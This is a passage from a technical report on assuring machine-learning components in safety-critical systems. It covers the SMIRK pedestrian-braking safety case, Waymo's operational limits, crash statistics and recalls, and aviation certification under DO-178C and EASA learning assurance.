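The developer largely decides how small the remaining risk must be. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the risk but sets no thresholds for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) adds that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the four areas depend on it. ISO suggests deriving a limit from traffic statistics, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres.

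### SMIRK and its operating domain

SMIRK handles only emergency braking, and the driver does all other driving. A radar tracks objects ahead. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to the detector, a neural network of the widely used YOLOv5 type. The detector draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. A second network, the filter, then checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data, and a set of simple rules rejects impossible detections, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the object passes all these checks, the car brakes at full power.

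Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a minimal ODD so that they could complete the safety case.

| | Inside the ODD | Excluded, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Single-lane asphalt with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, through open green fields | Towns, unmarked roads |
| Car | Up to 70 km/h, headlights off, clean sensors | Higher speeds, a dirty lens |
| Traffic and objects | None | Cars, cyclists, animals |
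| People | At most one, upright, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h | Groups, anyone who sits, lies down, hesitates or turns |
| Weather and light | Clear day, sun overhead | Night, low sun, rain, snow, fog |

Real roads rarely meet all these conditions for long. Even so, the safety case needed 34 separate items of evidence and argument.

### From one sentence to measurable limits

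SMIRK's single safety requirement is that it brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It may miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something else, which the developers call ghost braking. They rate this as potentially fatal too, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The detector must therefore recognise pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the four-second limit is reached, and the pedestrian recognition component as a whole must reject inputs unlike the training data.

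From here the argument follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method described by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) of the University of York in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. ISO 21448 covers the whole function from sensors to brakes, and AMLAS applies once the hazard analysis has assigned safety requirements to a learned component. In the first three of its six stages, the team defines the scope of the argument, turns the safety requirements into requirements for the model, and specifies and collects the data. It then trains the model and tests it internally, has it verified on data not used in training, and integrates it and tests the complete system.

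Each stage ends with a diagram that links claims to the evidence for them. SMIRK's top claim is that the detector satisfies its safety requirements within the ODD. One branch supports the requirements with the minutes of a formal inspection, another supports the data with automated checks of their distribution, and a third supports the model with test results. The argument holds only if the earlier hazard analysis gave the detector the right requirements.

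AMLAS prescribes the kinds of evidence but lets developers set the performance thresholds. SMIRK's main threshold, detecting 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues then checked that it worked for SMIRK. Other thresholds follow earlier research on pedestrian detection. The safety case does not derive any of them from an acceptable number of accidents. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of ISO 21448, has an annex on deriving a threshold this way for false activations of emergency brakes.

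The 80 metres fit the rest of the design, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. A limit on misses in single images isn't enough. One missed image delays braking by a tenth of a second, or about 2 metres at that speed, but a run of misses can use up the whole braking distance. Another requirement is therefore that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one image.

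### Eight people and five solids

The simulator's catalogue supplied eight human figures: three women, four men (one a road worker) and a boy. Each appears in 616 scenarios. In 560 of these, the figure crosses the road from the left or right, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it walks or runs along the road. Five geometric solids (a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid and cylinder) represent everything else the car might meet, with 20 scenarios each. The car is stationary in every recording. The simulator marks each person's position in the image, so the images don't need labelling by hand.

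Borg and colleagues required these data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. To be complete, for example, the data must include people at all distances from 10 to 100 metres and people who are partly hidden. To check balance, the team compared the human figures in the data with Swedish accident statistics. Men account for 57% of the deaths in collisions between vehicles and pedestrians and for half of SMIRK's human figures. Women account for 31% of the deaths, but the team raised their share of the figures to 37.5% to reduce a possible gender bias.

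The developers trained the detector on only three of the figures (two men and a woman, in casual or business clothes) and the cylinder. They tested it on another woman and man, the sphere and the cone. Engineers from Infotiv, a company in the project that had not helped develop the model, then verified it on a third woman, the boy, the road worker, the cube and the pyramid. Both sets of test images therefore showed people and solids absent from the training images, which is stricter than the common practice of splitting one pool of images at random.

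### Results against each requirement

The table gives results for the detector alone and with the filter. The percentages in the first three rows are shares of all images at the given distance, including the few without a pedestrian.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test, alone / with filter | Verification, alone / with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% / 95.9% | 96.1% / 94.4% |
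| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% / 0.31% | 0.18% / 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% / 0.012% | 0.21% / 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | at most 1% | 0.21% / 0.24% | 0.13% / 2.3% |
| Largest position error | at most 50 cm | 12.7 cm | 12.8 cm |

SMIRK also has to process ten images a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. The slowest took 51.6.

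The detector alone exceeds the limit for false detections on both data sets. The developers had set its confidence threshold to meet this limit with a safety margin on the development data, where the only geometric solid was a cylinder. Cones and spheres then produced four times as many false detections as the limit allows. SMIRK meets the limit with the filter, which rejected every solid. The remaining false detections were boxes that fitted a real pedestrian badly, and braking in these cases would usually be right.

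With the filter, SMIRK also fails the requirement on sequences in the verification data. The specification allows only 1%, and the measured figure is 2.3%. Borg and colleagues report the requirement as met because their results tables use a limit of 3%. The safety case gives no reason for the different limits, and there may be a slip in either place. An assessor would have to settle which limit applies before accepting the claim that SMIRK meets every requirement.

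Averages also hide weak results on parts of the data. The developers call a pedestrian occluded when the box around the person touches the edge of the image, which happens when someone enters or leaves the camera's view. The verification data contain 1,031 such images. The detector missed the person in 165 of them (16%), and with the filter the number rose to 226 (22%). The limit for missed pedestrians within 50 metres is 7%, and under another requirement SMIRK must perform as specified in all situations within the ODD. On a strict reading, SMIRK fails both requirements for people at the edge of the image. Borg and colleagues log the weakness as erroneous behaviour and describe it as expected, since occlusion is a known difficulty for object detectors.

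The detector does better with the boy once distance is taken into account. It misses him in about 6% of images overall, but almost all of these misses occur beyond 80 metres, where no requirement applies. Within 50 metres, it misses him in 0.81% of images, even with the filter.

The developers tested the complete system in 25 scenarios in which a moving car approached a pedestrian. They chose these from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit the person at almost its full 58 km/h. The car and pedestrian were about a second apart at the start, long enough for full braking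 to remove much of that speed. The safety case contains no explanation of why the car slowed so little. Both scenarios count as passed because SMIRK is only required to start braking. SMIRK did not brake in any of 13 further scenarios with a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid, and it passed all the tests again when the developers randomly varied the numerical settings by up to 10%.

### How the filter rejects unfamiliar inputs

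The filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. SMIRK's autoencoder reduces the data by about 97%. The developers trained it on pictures of pedestrians, so it should reconstruct a pedestrian well and a pyramid badly. SMIRK measures the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels and rejects the object if the result exceeds 0.004. They chose this threshold so that the number of rejected images roughly matched the number of cylinders in a set-aside part of the development data.

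The developers first fed the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a pyramid on the road changed too little of the image to stand out, so they switched to the contents of the detector's bounding box, stretched to a fixed shape. The autoencoder still couldn't reliably separate people from geometric shapes at very close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away.

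The filter improves one safety property but worsens another. On the verification data, it removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 missed pedestrians, all within 50 metres. The road worker accounts for 2,546 of the additional misses (92%), the boy for 203 and the woman for 13. The detector had recognised the road worker in these images, but the filter rejected those detections, probably because his clothes differ from those of the three people in the training data.

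Borg and colleagues don't give the road worker's miss rate at close range, but it can be estimated from their results. All the pedestrian figures went through the same scenarios, so about 30,700 images show him within 50 metres. The filter rejected him in about 8% of them, which is above the 7% limit. The developers checked the limits separately for the child, whose images they call the most troublesome part of the data, but not for the road worker, although his job puts him on the road.

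These misses may matter less in actual driving than they appear to. A fast car starts to brake before it is within 50 metres of a person, so the misses mainly affect cars travelling below about 45 km/h and people who appear late. SMIRK braked at once in all four system tests with the road worker, at speeds from 20 to 46 km/h. But once SMIRK has rejected an object, it permanently treats that object as an anomaly, so a single bad image can prevent it from braking for a person.

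A more recent study of a detector for laser-scanner data, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), argues that developers must establish the conditions under which a performance target holds. It notes that ISO/PAS 8800 provides for AI systems that meet their safety requirements in only part of the input space. Under that approach, developers would need separate results for road workers at close range and people at the edge of the image, and would have to improve the system or restrict its use based on those results.

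### Claims that depend on the narrow domain

The "only if" half of the safety requirement depends most on the ODD. In the system tests, SMIRK did not brake for four kinds of geometric solid, which may be enough if the ODD contains few other objects. A country road can have deer, cyclists, signposts and tarpaulins, some of which look more like a person than a pyramid does.

The rule that a rejected object stays rejected is safe only if there is one object. If a traffic cone stood beside a road worker, SMIRK would have to keep track of which one it had rejected. The radar calculation also assumes constant speed and direction, so if someone waited at the roadside and then stepped out, SMIRK would have far less than four seconds to brake.

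The restrictions also weaken the case for the filter. Sudden braking is dangerous largely because a vehicle behind may run into the car, and the ODD has no other traffic. The filter therefore makes the system miss more pedestrians to prevent sudden braking that would seldom hurt anyone there. The filter would be more useful in traffic, but other vehicles would also hide pedestrians and add many more objects that the detector could mistake for them.

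### What a simulator leaves out

The simulated world contains only what a script puts there. A detector learns what is not a pedestrian from the rest of each image, and in these images only the clouds changed. The developers had to add pictures of the cylinder before the detector could tell people from solids at all. Data from a real road would contain thousands of incidental objects, and Borg and colleagues leave open how to specify such variety for synthetic data.

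The simulated sensors are simplified as well. All pedestrians return the same radar signal, and all solids return the signal of a simple sphere. SMIRK's tests leave out windscreen optics and vibration, which ISO mentions as possible causes of poor sensor data. Results also vary between simulators. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

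The simulation is weakest on area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios. Borg and colleagues tested only scenarios they could script from the catalogue, and the random variation of 10% produces only scenarios similar to those. The 208,884 verification images show just three people and two solids in successive, nearly identical frames, so they support only weak statistical conclusions about other people. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real car and the work on data and deployment to change most. That work would have to include a search for unknown scenarios.

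### Leaving the domain unnoticed

Suppose the car is still on the road at dusk. SMIRK has no component that checks the light, the weather or the type of road. The radar detects a person ahead, and the detector receives a dark image. If the detector misses the person, the car does not brake, because there is no box for the filter to check. Even if it detects the person, the filter may reject the dark image as unfamiliar and prevent the car from braking. The filter can only veto braking, so it cannot compensate for a missed pedestrian.

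Under the safety case, this outcome is acceptable because the driver remains in control. A car whose emergency brake stays inactive is in principle no worse than a car without one. But SMIRK works in the background and has no display, so the driver may be relying on it without being warned that it is inactive. ISO classifies switching on a system outside its ODD as misuse by the driver, but that category fits badly here because the driver doesn't switch SMIRK on.

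A warning would only partly help. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of systems that decline to decide when they are unsure. A model may not decline when it should, because it can be confident and wrong about something it never learned. When it does decline, the driver needs time to understand the situation and react, which may take longer than the four seconds left before a collision. A useful warning would have to come when the light fades, before anyone is on the road.

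The filter's abandoned first version might be able to check whether the car is still within its operational design domain (ODD), since it examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and fog. Borg and colleagues expect future designs to combine several views of the image. The car could then switch the brake off at dusk and tell the driver, so that part of the written ODD would be enforced automatically. The developers would also have to show how often this second filter fails to detect dusk, and the simulator provides no data for that because it always shows midday.

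## Robotaxis confined to a mapped service area

A robotaxi has no driver who can take over at dusk or in fog, so its operator has to keep it within its ODD. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, leads the US market and publishes its driverless mileage, which its competitors do not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined Waymo's record. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) classes the cars as Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, meaning they do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions.

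### How Waymo limits its service

The outermost limit is a geofence, a boundary on a digital map. The car tracks its own position and its route planner uses only roads inside the boundary, so a passenger can't book a trip beyond it. This part of the ODD is easy to enforce because a robotaxi already has to measure its position to drive, whereas SMIRK would have needed an extra detector to notice dusk.

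In California, Waymo's cars have to stay within the area permitted by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and within the parts of that area that Waymo chooses to serve. Until November 2025, the permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in Southern California, mainly the city of Los Angeles. The DMV then added the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Waymo had not yet announced when it would serve the new areas.

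Waymo also limits its service by road type. It began with surface streets and has added freeways only in some cities. Because Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit, the choice of roads also caps their speed. The weather the cars face depends partly on where they operate, and none of the cities in Waymo's crash data gets much snow. During intense rain, Waymo restricts access to areas where flash floods might occur, according to a company statement in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

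Remote assistance helps with some of the situations that still arise within these limits. When the software encounters something unusual, it can contact a human agent, who provides information about the surroundings while the software keeps driving. Waymo says remote assistance was part of the design from the beginning and cites an independent audit that found the programme in line with industry practice.

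The limits widened in steps, and some later narrowed. The table combines dates from IIHS, IBTimes UK, Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Public driverless service begins in Phoenix |
| 2022 to 2024 | San Francisco, Los Angeles and, on a limited scale, Austin follow |
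| November 2025 | Freeway driving begins in California |
| May 2026 | Waymo serves 11 US markets and pauses freeway driving |
| July 2026 | Freeway driving resumes |
| August 2026 | The service area grows in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego |
| November 2026 | Waymo serves 15 metropolitan areas, had offered freeway rides in five of them, and stops freeway rides everywhere |

### Safety cases and type approval

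UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a design, test method or number of test miles. A developer can support a claim about pedestrian detection with simulations, road tests, redundant sensors or a combination. The standard lists many topics and known pitfalls that the safety case has to address, and an independent assessor checks it.

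This approach suits learned components better than the technique tables of IEC 61508 do. But UL 4600, like ISO 21448, sets no limit on the vehicle's overall risk, so much depends on the criteria developers choose and on the assessor's judgement.

UL 4600 also requires developers to monitor safety performance indicators, measurements that can reveal a false assumption in the safety case. If a safety case assumes that cars remain stopped behind a school bus, each violation is evidence against that assumption, even if nobody is hurt. Waymo prepares its own safety case before it releases a new configuration, and the top claim is that the configuration poses no unreasonable risk.

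In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out the approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. It applies only to vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, travel between fixed points on a predefined route, or park themselves in predefined facilities. The manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain (ODD), submit its safety analysis and undergo an audit of its safety management. Tests on tracks and public roads follow, and the manufacturer has to report on the vehicles' performance in service. As adopted in 2022, the regulation allowed only small series, which meant up to 1,500 passenger cars of a type per year.

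UN Regulation No. 157, the United Nations' first regulation on self-driving cars, covers only systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways with a human ready to take over, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations has since drafted two versions of general rules for automated driving systems, one for countries with type approval and one for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both combine a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer, physical tests and monitoring in service. The forum scheduled the vote on both for June 2026.

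The US has no type approval, so its authorities control robotaxis mainly through state permits and through recalls, which NHTSA oversees. Ullrich and colleagues consider such differences between countries another hurdle for manufacturers that want to sell one product in several markets.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest crash comparison covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. They drove 92 million of these miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The comparison leaves out freeways.

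The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, also excluding freeways. Crash rates vary between neighbourhoods, so Waymo weights the benchmark by where its own cars drive. It counts every crash that meets a category's definition, regardless of fault. The table gives the number of vehicles involved in crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
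|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92 to 98% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's published figures using the standard method for counts of rare events, treating the benchmark as exact. In the first row, the figures imply three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. For a count of three, the 95% interval is 0.6 to 8.8, and dividing by 58 gives 1 to 15% of the human rate. The intervals include only chance variation, not error from a badly matched benchmark.

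Human drivers fail to report many crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records and raises its benchmark for the human injury rate accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction.

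The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93.

Most of the variation between cities comes from the human drivers' crash rates. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, although Waymo's rates in the two cities are fairly similar. An error in a city's benchmark would considerably change its percentage reduction.

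Waymo's researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals, in papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues). Outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation, but the company chose the benchmark and supplied the mileage.

IIHS made its own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the federal crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Of the 736 relevant crashes across several companies, 22% met that standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

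The two analyses have similar results for injury crashes, which IIHS found were 81% lower, but different results for individual cities. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes among its three biggest markets. In Austin, where the sample was small, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human rate. Part of the difference probably comes from the minor crashes that IIHS included. An earlier Waymo study over 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), likewise found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Waymo's weighting towards streets with more crashes may explain some of the rest.

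Critics object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). They say the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. In a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. The study does not compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers alone, and Waymo says the mileage data for such a comparison are lacking.

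The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to report a separate result on deaths, and it combines results from all versions of its software, so a good record from older versions could hide a problem in a new one. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues in Infobae's article that such totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Crash statistics leave out most of the events that led to Waymo's recalls, because nobody was hurt in them.

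### Unexpected events on permitted roads

A geofence can exclude a mountain pass or a snowy city, along with every situation that occurs only there. On the remaining streets, a creek can still flood, the power can fail, and a police officer can direct traffic by hand. In terms of the error formula for the hand detector, the geofence sets the share p(s) of some situations to zero but leaves the others as common as they are on the streets inside it. Expanding the service can also raise a share that was small.

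San Antonio was still on Waymo's list of planned cities in December 2025. On 4 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo there had to be pulled from high water, and on 20 April floodwater from Salado Creek swept another one away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). The second car had been on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), is that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a potentially impassable flooded lane.

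Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, but the recall didn't take them off the road, because Waymo owns them and can change their software remotely. By 20 April, it had already tightened the weather limits and updated the maps as an interim remedy, and NHTSA (2026) asked for an amended report describing the permanent one. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the tighter limits were evidently not enough.

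Waymo responded to the floods by restricting where and when its cars drive. School buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city, so the same kind of restriction was hardly practical for them, and Waymo had to change the software.

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on while its signals were still on. Austin's school district listed 19 violations. In one, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall in December.

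The district reported at least five violations after Waymo had told it of a fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles into whether the remedy had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In the terms of ISO 21448, encounters with school buses were a known hazardous scenario. The developers had tried to fix the problem and needed field data to discover that it persisted.

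On 8 May 2026, a Waymo crashed after it stopped correctly but failed to stay stopped, as with the school buses. An officer directing traffic at an intersection had signalled it to stop. Cross-traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Tests of whether a detector recognises a bus or an officer in single images would not reveal this error, because it concerns how long an earlier signal remains valid. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November.

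In December 2025, a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. Waymo said its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a remote agent for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers were delayed. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, said it was looking into the incident. Waymo announced an update that would give the software information about regional outages so that cars could cross such intersections more decisively.

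Remote assistance works as a backup as long as the cars need help at different times. An outage can leave hundreds of cars needing the same help within an hour, so a safety case can't treat their requests as independent. It also can't assume that stopping is a safe state, because many stationary cars can block a street for fire engines and ambulances, even though one is usually only a nuisance.

### Closed freeway lanes

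On freeways, Waymo tried both restrictions and new software. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane in the Bay Area and entered an active construction zone. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving the next day, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

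Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and began installing new software on 16 June (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). Freeway rides resumed in July. The cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame.

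The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic, so that people can remove debris or attend to a crash on the road ahead. A traffic break moves along the road and lasts only a few minutes, so it is hard to mark on a map in advance.

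On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Its recall of 19 November covers 4,488 vehicles and bars them from freeways until Waymo has a permanent remedy. Waymo could do this within days because it controls the whole fleet, whereas the makers of privately owned cars would first have to get an update to each owner's vehicle.

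Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 closed-lane incidents, but so few cases are weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. If each had the same independent chance of a collision, that chance could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The people at risk include construction workers on foot next to fast-moving cars. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it can't establish whether these incidents are harmless either.

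Better maps could prevent some of the closed-lane incidents, but Waymo can't control whether road authorities report closures promptly or crews place cones where they said they would. The DMV therefore requires Waymo to show that the cars themselves can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they return to freeways. Meanwhile, Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

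## Learned functions in aircraft, from DO-178C to learning assurance

Aviation authorities approve a design before it carries passengers, so they have to decide earlier than California's DMV, which judged Waymo's freeway driving by what the cars did on the road. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept the same standards as evidence. For conventional software, these standards link the worst effect of a failure on the aircraft to individual lines of code. Neither authority has a finished equivalent for neural networks.

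A simple aircraft emergency braking system shows how the link works and where a neural network breaks it. Pai (2025), who works for a NASA contractor, analyses such a system in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network searches images from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew if they are about to enter a taxiway from the wrong end or turn onto a service road. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai considers only the warning.

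### From a failure condition to a line of code

Three standards divide the work. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, ARP4761 the methods of safety assessment, and DO-178C the software.

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each function can fail. The braking system might give no warning when one is needed, or give one for no reason. Each of these is a failure condition, and they rate it by its worst credible effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The rating determines both a limit on how often the failure may occur and a development assurance level (DAL). The table shows the usual values for large aeroplanes. Regulators accept weaker limits for severe failures in light aircraft.

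| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every statement and decision, and each condition's effect on its decision |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Every statement and decision |
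| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | No coverage requirement |

A missing warning about a No Entry sign counts as minor because the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, and the system only helps if they are distracted.

The engineers then divide the limit among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. For rare events, probabilities add where either of two events is enough and multiply where both have to happen. Two independent power supplies that each fail once in 100,000 hours will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Two copies of one program do not provide this benefit, because both make the same mistake on the same input.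 In conventional practice, the fault tree therefore contains failure rates for hardware only, while software receives a DAL.

DO-178C sets out the work that each DAL requires. Programmers write high-level requirements for what the program has to do, then refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from without further information. They also link the requirements, code and tests to one another. At higher DALs, someone other than the author has to do more of the checks.

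### Where a network breaks the chain

The hazard assessment doesn't depend on how the software was made, so a missed sign is a minor failure whether a programmer or a training algorithm produced the detector. Engineers can still write the high-level requirement that the detector must recognise a No Entry sign from 85 metres away, but they also need low-level requirements, and a trained network has none. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write these standards, places the break here, because a machine develops the low-level design and nobody can trace it directly to the purpose of the function. The sign detector then has the same problems as the press's hand detector: its weights are untraceable, and a single image is enough for full structural coverage.

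Developers train a network on powerful computers, with programming tools that are often unsuitable for flight software, and then transfer it to a much smaller computer in the aircraft. The transfer can change the network's outputs slightly, for example if the aircraft's computer stores the weights with fewer digits.

The difficulty depends on the assurance level. At DAL D, DO-178C requires developers to test the program only against its high-level requirements and doesn't require structural coverage, so a neural network conflicts with few of its rules. From DAL C upwards, the lack of low-level requirements becomes an obstacle. According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, last updated in July 2024, assurance of such systems can't rely on traditional methods.

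### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the result performs as required, including on inputs it has never received. EASA developed the idea with the Swiss company Daedalean in reports from 2020 and 2021, and credits the first report with the W-shaped process. Daedalean helped to shape the guidance and was later one of the early applicants, seeking approval for its own products.

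Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code and up the right side through increasingly comprehensive tests. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes a W, formed by adding a V for learning to the usual one. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, wrote the 2025 conference paper. For the sign detector, the first V would run down from the requirements through data collection to training and then up through tests of the trained model on separate data. In the second V, the engineers would transfer the verified model to the aircraft's computer, show that it still performs as well there, and test it as part of the braking system.

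The process treats the network and the conventional code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs as one unit, called the AI constituent or machine learning constituent. This unit has its own ODD, which is much more exact than a robotaxi company's list of roads and weather because it describes the inputs that reach the network. For the sign detector, it would include distances of up to 85 metres, taxiing speeds of up to 30 knots, and ranges for brightness, blur and wear on the signs. Pai adds that developers need to know how often each kind of input occurs.

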